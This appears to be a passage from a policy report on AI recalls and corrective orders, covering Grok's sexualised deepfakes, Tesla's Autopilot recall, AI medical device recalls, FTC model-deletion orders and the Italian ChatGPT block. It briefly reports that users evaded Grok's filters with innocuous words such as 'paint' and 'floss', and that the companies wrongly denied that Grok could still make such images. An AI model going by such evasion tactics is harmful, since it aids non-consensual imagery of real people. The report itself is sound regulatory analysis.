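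In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok, a chatbot from its sister company xAI. People used it to digitally undress real women and children in photos. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

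The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they learned of the problem on 28 December, according to the Commissioner's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). If so, every image in the estimate was made after they knew. They immediately started searching for and removing illegal images, but did not introduce technical limits until 8 January.

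| Date in 2026 | What the companies changed | What was still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Blocked undressing requests to Grok's public account on X and limited image generation there to paying users | Editing images through Grok's own website |
| 14 January | Extended the block to the other versions of Grok | *The Guardian* could still make undressing videos, it reported on 16 January |
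| By 20 January | Put strict safeguards in place worldwide, according to their lawyers | A Dutch charity made an undressing video on 9 March |

The first limits restricted who could use the tool and where. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* reports that people could avoid the paywall through the separate website. Agence Europe's *X’s restricting Grok AI to paying users “doesn’t change” fundamental issue* reports that the European Commission said the paywall did not change its "fundamental issue". X then said Grok would stop undressing real people in countries where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Such a block would still let Grok do this everywhere else. Indonesia and Malaysia went further and temporarily blocked the whole chatbot.

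The Canadian report describes users who got past filters on the requests themselves by using harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

**The Dutch ban.** On 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" denied that Grok could still produce intimate images of real people without consent. Three days later, the charity Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and got a video of him undressing. The Amsterdam District Court also noted that the defence contradicted itself by arguing both that Grok could no longer generate child abuse images and that nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

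On 26 March, the court prohibited xAI from generating such material and X from offering Grok while it could still produce it. Both companies had to explain in writing how they had complied. The penalty for noncompliance is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

In Canada, the companies reported that their measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" on X. They did not say what the total had been, and xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images on the standalone version. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that they suspend the image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, but promised annual outside audits and quarterly reports. "I can't force them to do it," the commissioner said, as quoted in insauga's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy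 law*. In June, the commissioner's office recorded the complaint as well-founded and not resolved.

The same month, journalists at *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). That could mean the filters still failed, or only that nobody had removed older images. In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, 2026).

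The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January 2026 in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. The case was still undecided in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and asks whether new bans will help if the EU does not vigorously enforce the laws it has.

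An image generator like Grok is not normally a high-risk system, so the duty to correct in Article 20 would not have covered it. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate such images. The AI Office would enforce that ban against Grok because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot. Unlike the Canadian commissioner, the Office can order a company to restrict a system, but the Grok case cannot show how fast it would do so.

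### Tesla's recall by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the US without asking owners to bring them in, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Campaign 23V838000*. The recall concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls speed. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes too weak for a system that needs constant supervision by the driver.

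The remedy was an update with extra alerts and controls to keep drivers attentive. Tesla began releasing it on 7 December, according to a post on Advanced Driving Hub, five days before it filed the recall report. The investigation that established the defect lasted two years and examined roughly 1,000 crashes, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

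In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation to check whether the remedy worked. It had three main concerns:

- Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it.
- In a preliminary analysis, NHTSA counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the update.
- When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

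The crash count alone does not show that the update failed, because it does not account for how far the updated cars had driven or how many crashes the update prevented. The camera test is more informative because it compares both versions under the same conditions, but it covers only one situation, and NHTSA described it as preliminary.

This recall shows why an authority should not treat an installed update as proof of a repair. If the provider of a CV screener released a bias correction as an optional setting, every customer could have the update installed while many still had the correction turned off. The recall is not a precedent for Article 20, however, because the AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law.

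### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in *JAMA Health Forum*, covers 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events.

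Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused the most recalls, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

A separate analysis of 903 devices also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated 3.3 times the recall hazard of others, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no real difference.

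Neither result proves that trials would have prevented the recalls. Manufacturers can bring many devices to the US market by showing that they resemble an existing product, which often requires no new trial, and the devices that skip trials may be riskier kinds. The numbers are also weak evidence about shutdowns, because a recall under US device law can be a correction on site, such as a software update, and the fault may lie in a label or an overheating part instead of the AI.

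The timing matters most for providers under the AI Act, because a monitoring plan that produces no useful data until the second year would come too late for many of these faults. The low overall rate of recalls is harder to interpret, because a recall requires somebody to notice the fault, and people may not notice that a scanner misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients.

### US orders to delete models

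The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models built on data they should not have had. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum switched on face recognition for most users by default, used their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos.

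In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

The face recognition system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the closest of these cases to a high-risk system under the AI Act. Rite Aid used it to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers after false matches. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in over 130 shops. The FTC found that Rite Aid had not properly tested the system's accuracy or monitored its errors. In December 2023, the FTC banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models derived from them.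 If Rite Aid later uses a similar system, it must stop whenever it cannot control the risks.

These orders came late. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in 2020, and Everalbum had closed its app before its settlement. Everalbum's business continued under the name Paravision, which said its newest model used none of the app's photos, so deletion removed a product the company had already replaced.

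Deleting a model is a good remedy when it was trained on unlawfully obtained data, because deletion avoids doubt about whether retraining or unlearning has removed the data's influence. But deletion does not repair anything, and a new model trained on lawful data can still be inaccurate or biased. The AI Act does not list deletion among a provider's corrective actions, so an authority that wanted it would probably have to rely on its general power to have a product destroyed or made inoperable.

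### What happened to users

Many Italians got round the ChatGPT block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) used Google searches and traffic on the anonymity network Tor to show a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship. One such tool, a virtual private network (VPN), makes a user in Milan appear to be in another country. Country blocks are therefore least effective against the people most determined to use a system. This matters more when a system is blocked for producing deepfakes than when it is blocked for lacking a privacy notice.

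The same paper estimated that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study of more than 36,000 programmers found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The loss from suddenly withdrawing an AI system depends on what people used it for and how easily they could manage without it.

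In February 2023, around the time of the Italian order, Luka removed erotic role play from its Replika app for users worldwide. The order covered only Italian users' data and did not demand this change, so it is unclear whether the order caused it. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that users felt their companion had become a different being. Some mourned the old version and valued the new one less. Luka restored the feature for existing customers in March.

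Replika kept running throughout, so withdrawing even one function can harm people. The Act requires warnings to companies in the supply chain, but not to people who have come to depend on a chatbot. None of these cases involved a system that a hospital or emergency service relied on.

### Which faults did companies repair?

The clearest repairs concerned narrow faults. Under certain conditions, X accounts that had not passed an age check could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. X changed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of its case without making a finding. Ofcom's investigation into illegal content, which it had opened on the same day in January, was still open in October. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over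 Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images because UK law did not cover it.

An age gate follows a rule that engineers can write down and check. An image generator accepts an unlimited range of requests, so a single success proves that a fault remains, while no number of failures proves that it has gone. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get a forbidden image and none succeeds, the true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about:

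3 / *n*

After 3,000 failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.1%. If users made 200,000 attempts a day, as many as 200 could succeed. The calculation also assumes that the testers' requests resemble those of real users, who may since have found a new word like "floss".

Who has to prove that a repair works therefore matters a great deal. NHTSA itself tested Tesla's update. The Dutch court and the Canadian commissioner expected the companies to demonstrate that their safeguards worked, and neither considered a list of new measures sufficient. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm deletion in a sworn statement, which is easy to obtain but hard for outsiders to verify.

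Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must be able to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Its position is therefore closer to that of X and xAI in Canada than to Everalbum's. But Article 20 does not require the provider to send anyone test results after a repair, so unless an authority asks, a customer may be the first outsider to test the repaired system.
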